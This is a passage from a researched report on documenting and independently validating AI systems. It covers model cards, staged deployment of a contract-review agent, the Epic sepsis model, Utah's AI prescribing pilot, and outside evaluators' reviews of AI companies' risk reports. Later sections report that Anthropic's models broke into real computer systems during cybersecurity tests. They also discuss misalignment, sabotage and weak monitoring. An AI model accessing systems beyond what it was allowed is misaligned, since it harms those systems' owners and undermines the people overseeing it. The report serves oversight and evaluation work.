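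| Outside tests | None | The firm treats every figure as the vendor's own |
| Energy use | 2 watt-hours per contract | None |

The two rows of results would change the decision most. The model scored 99% on typed contracts and 79% on scanned ones, so using it without checking its output would be worthwhile only for the typed ones.

The row on missing clauses is easier to overlook. The agent was right on 99% of typed contracts mainly because 95% of them were complete. When a clause was missing, it failed to notice 20% of the time. If 10% of the firm's own typed contracts lacked a clause, rather than the 5% in the test, the agent would be wrong on 2% of them, and the firm would lose an average of 2 dollars per contract by using it unchecked. The managers could not work this out from the 99% figure alone.

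The card also shows why a count of completed fields is a poor measure of quality. It would have eight of its nine entries if the vendor left out either energy use or the scanned contracts. The firm would lose nothing without the entry on energy use, but without the one on scanned contracts it might apply the 99% to its scans.

### Whether documentation produces calibrated trust

Good documentation makes a claim specific enough to refute. An agent that is 99% accurate on typed contracts should make about three errors in 300. If the firm's lawyer read 300 typed contracts and found that the agent was wrong on 12, the managers could conclude that the 99% figure does not hold for their files. A vendor that had advertised only "95% accurate" could reply that it meant other contracts. Details also help outsiders find problems that the developer did not mention. OpenAI had disclosed which version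 of the virology test it used, so Reed and colleagues could explain why its two models appeared equal.

But whoever fills in a card usually wants to sell or promote the model. They can choose which results to include, and readers can't see the ones they left out. Standard forms limit this by making some omissions visible, as when Dhar and colleagues had to leave fields empty. The forms do little about false entries, or true ones from badly designed tests. A completed card can make weak evidence look thorough. In the skin-cancer study, Ventura and colleagues found that disclosing a limitation even raised people's trust in the system.

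A card also affects only the people who open it, and download figures give only indirect evidence of how much people use cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and reports that when researchers added detailed cards to models, this had a moderate effect on downloads. Some people seem to notice cards, then, although Chae and colleagues' results suggest that a card's thoroughness has little to do with which models become most popular. Downloads also don't show whether people understood the card or relied on the model sensibly.

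Few experiments appear to have tested documentation directly on readers. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, received either a short card or a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits. On average, people with the card finished their tasks faster and did them better, though some participants thought the card was too simple for complex decisions. The result supports short documents, but people can do a task well with a card and still trust the system too much or too little.

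*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* describes two experiments with labels for an AI device in cardiology. Patients found the labels easy to understand. Their trust and willingness to use the device depended most on its performance, approval by regulators, supervision by a health professional, and what the AI added to their care. Whether the developer had tested the device on outside data or only on its own mattered less to them. This is worrying because a high performance figure deserves less trust if it comes only from the developer's own data. Patients may reasonably expect a regulator to check this, but no regulator does so for the contract firm.

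Neither experiment tested whether readers trust good systems more than bad ones. Researchers could test this by writing equally polished cards for systems of different quality and measuring how much more readers relied on the better systems. Until someone does, there is little reason to expect that publishing a card will calibrate readers' trust by itself. The strongest case for documentation is that it helps readers who do their own calculations or tests, as the firm's managers could with the nine entries above.

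The managers can also learn more from a bad score than from a good one, because a vendor has little reason to invent a bad one. The firm can probably believe the 79% on scanned contracts and keep its staff working on those files. Somebody other than the vendor should check the 99% on typed contracts, because that figure sells the product.

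## Independent validation and staged deployment

External validation means testing a system on data and in settings that its developer did not choose. The firm can do much of this itself if it runs the tests in the right order. Testing on old files is the cheapest and safest way to start, but some errors appear only when the agent works on new contracts, and others only when people act on its reports.

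### Seven stages for the contract agent

| Stage | What the firm does | Errors that earlier stages cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim | Writes down the version, the kinds of contract, what counts as an error and how many errors it will accept | A vague claim, or a standard that shifts once results arrive |
| Held-out cases | Runs the agent on contracts that neither the model nor the vendor's engineers have seen | Memorised answers, and prompts fitted to the vendor's test |
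| Own past cases | Runs it on the firm's archive and has a lawyer check the reports | Trouble with the firm's own layouts, templates and amendments |
| Silent run | Lets it review new contracts while staff decide without seeing its reports | Missing attachments and other problems of live work |
| Use with checks | Acts on the reports after a trainee has checked them | Staff who trust the agent too much or too little |
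| Monitoring | Has a lawyer reread a random sample every month | Gradual changes in the contracts, and rare failures |
| Revalidation | Tests every new version before using it | Skills that the new version has lost |

The managers want to use the agent unchecked on typed contracts without amendments, where the firm can tolerate a failure rate of 1.96%. One suitable test would allow at most 12 errors in 1,000 contracts. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1.96% would pass less than 5% of the time, while one that is right on 99% of contracts would pass about 79% of the time. The managers should also decide in advance what they will do if the agent makes more than 12 errors.

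Paying a lawyer to read 1,000 contracts would cost about $100,000, but the silent run makes the test much cheaper. Staff review every new contract by hand anyway, so the lawyer needs to read only those on which the staff and the agent disagree. If staff are wrong on 3% of contracts and the agent on 1%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 39 of the 1,000. The lawyer won't see errors that the staff and the agent share, but those don't affect the decision to buy, because they would have happened without the agent too.

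The silent run also avoids clues that an archive contains by accident, because it uses new contracts that lawyers haven't yet commented on. If a lawyer once typed "no cap!" in a comment on an old contract, the agent could find the missing cap by reading the comment.

Nobody acts on the agent's reports during the silent run, so the run can't show how people will treat them. A trainee may check the first fifty reports carefully and skim the next five hundred. Once the agent is in use, the firm can keep the 1,000 contracts and their settled answers, and run each new version of the agent on them overnight. It should not give the answers to the vendor, which might train its next model on them.

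### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have learned why it matters to test a model on their own patients. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, built a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

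*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold used, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

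Part of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and on when doctors began treatment, while Wong and colleagues applied clinical criteria. The model's inputs also included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a warning may be accurate, but it comes too late to be useful. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues tested the model at Michigan again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they excluded scores from after doctors had recognised a possible infection, the model did no better than chance.

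Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it could not have raised the score of 0.63, because that score is calculated across all thresholds. In 2022 Epic revised the model so that hospitals could train it on their own patients' data, and it changed the definition of sepsis. The Michigan results are therefore weak evidence about the newer version.

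Outside tests of language-model products have also contradicted their advertising. LexisNexis promoted its legal research assistant as providing "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 questions to that product and two from Thomson Reuters. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. The team ran the tests in 2024 and included questions with false premises, so these are not error rates for ordinary use today. On a close reading, LexisNexis promised only that its links led to real documents, but a busy lawyer could easily have thought it was promising correct answers.

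### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a trial in which the checks on an AI system loosen in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla Health's system, which writes new prescriptions for acne and can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

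By the zero-failure calculation, 100 patients without an error would rule out a failure rate above 2.95% with 95% confidence, and 500 would rule out one above 0.6%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of making none on 500.

These limits cover only errors that the physician notices. If physicians catch half of the errors, 500 clean reviews rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%. Physicians who see the AI's proposal before forming their own opinion may also tend to agree with it. Acne treatments take weeks to work, so a review soon after the decision can show that a prescription looked reasonable, but not whether it worked.

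Five hundred patients would also be too few to reveal much about rare harms or small groups. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing among them. If 50 of the 500 had very dark skin, a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of 5.8% for that group.

If the weekly sample is small, the physician will be slow to notice changes. Suppose the physician checks 20 patients a week and an update raises the error rate to 2%. Each sample would have a one-in-three chance of containing an error, so the physician would take three weeks on average to see one. Acne cream is a sensible product for this kind of trial because most mistakes will be mild and reversible.

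The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits how the company can use a good result. The agreement lasts twelve months, expressly does not endorse the technology, and forbids the company from implying in advertising that the state does. The company also can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the AI's output, so it still has a financial reason to find errors that physicians miss.

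### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Neither the firm nor Utah can test the newest models before their release. Developers test these models themselves, with help from a few outside organisations on terms the developers have agreed to. In the least extensive arrangement, outsiders get a nearly finished model for a short time. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 this way before its release in September.

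Such tests can miss a lot. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is training a model or using it internally. These risks also depend on the company's monitoring, which outsiders cannot examine by testing the model.

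In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would work inside the company with access like an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the four have published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

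| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | The model for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers and an interview | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR signed off the final text |
| METR inside Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
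| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The OpenAI arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce can at least report which requests OpenAI declined, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

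Funding also complicates independent evaluation. METR tested Mythos 5.1 without payment, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Such unpaid work depends on other funders, and METR raised about 71 million dollars in commitments in the six months to August 2026. By contrast, the consulting company Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models under an arrangement in which each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

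### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's recent reviews show what outsiders can add by reading a developer's private evidence. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals Anthropic did not intend. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

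The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They may not reach the same conclusion about the next model, which may be more capable.

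The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

In November METR published another assessment, this time with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it could help other developers move faster.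 METR was free to disclose the redactions, but readers still have to trust its judgment of the hidden evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one. METR shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, some of its employees have close friends at those companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges is right that METR has no power comparable to a bank regulator's, but METR can still be a meaningful check. Although it cannot make Anthropic act on its criticisms, it has published some that a company would prefer not to read, including that Anthropic may have missed its own warning sign.

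Even preparing for an outside review can expose errors. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting material for METR, the outside reviewer, staff discovered a set of records that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

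### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Its author divides the main claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including one that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Four sub-claims support the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. They cover earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the models' actual training, and the results of alignment tests.

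The contract firm could write a much shorter case for using the agent unchecked on typed contracts without amendments.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent is wrong on less than 1.96% of these contracts | At most 12 errors in 1,000 during the silent run |
| An overlooked clause costs about 5,000 dollars | The firm's records of past disputes |
| Scanned contracts and amendments go to staff instead | None |
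| The version stays the same | The vendor's duty to give notice |

The third row lacks evidence because somebody has to sort the typed contracts from the scanned ones, and nobody has tested how accurately this is done. That gap would be easier to overlook in a ten-page memo. Suppose 5% of the contracts sorted as typed are really scans. The agent is wrong on 1% of typed contracts and 21% of scanned ones, so its failure rate on the contracts sorted as typed would be 2.0%, just above the firm's limit.

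A structured case also lets critics say which parts they doubt. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to lead to catastrophe, but found that several sub-claims were weak and needed further analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has objected that such cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and stop when the argument seems complete. For example, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after its operators had approved a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety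 case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that an ordinary report is just as open to this bias and makes it harder to spot. They recommend having someone else attack the case by listing ways each sub-claim could be false, and requiring an answer to each. This is a good reply only if the critic reads the evidence. The Nimrod inquiry found that the case's independent adviser had approved it without reading the main reports. METR's reviewers evidently read Anthropic's, since they could identify the weak sub-claims.

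### Who should do the testing

Developers know which settings bring out a model's best performance and can search hundreds of millions of records, while outside testers often lack the time to catch up. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR tested OpenAI's o3 and expected more elicitation work to produce higher scores. If outsiders find that a model can't do something dangerous, the developer's own attempts are therefore important additional evidence.

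Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter a product, which matters most for claims that help to sell it, but they can still be careless. *HATCH* (Charania, 2026) discusses two rankings of robot-control systems. In one, the company that ran the ranking had its own model in first place by mid-2026. The other relied on volunteers at many institutions, and its organisers had to withdraw results after finding that some volunteers had not completed their assigned tests. A company's first place on its own ranking may be deserved, but someone else needs to confirm it, and someone other than the volunteer needs to confirm that assigned tests were completed.

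Outsiders can also rerun a developer's or researcher's own test. This is a weaker check than external validation because it uses the original data and code, but published results often fail it. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 1,463 results from the main tables of 36 machine-learning papers from a leading 2026 conference. The protocol called for five people to work separately on each result, with help from AI coding agents. The researchers counted a published score as reproduced if it fell within about three standard deviations of the five reruns' average, or within 1% if that was wider.

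| Outcome | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | 70.3% |
| Ran, but gave a different score | 12.5% |
| Missing files, broken code or similar faults | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 4.4% |

About 15% of the results that people managed to rerun did not match the published ones. The rate is probably higher for published AI research in general, because the researchers considered only highly rated papers with public code and excluded several whose code or files were unavailable. A mismatch can come from an unstated setting, so it does not prove misconduct. The range that counted as a match was also wide for unstable results. In almost a third of the successful cases, the five reruns differed from one another by more than 10% of the published score.

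Wang and colleagues had an AI agent repair the code and write down the exact steps for each experiment. With this package, other agents reproduced 92.6% of the results that people had already confirmed, compared with 76.4% when they started from the original code. The firm could ask its vendor for a similar package containing the test contracts, settings and scoring program. Rerunning the test would show whether the vendor had reported its results correctly, but the managers would still need the silent run to learn how the agent does on the firm's own contracts.
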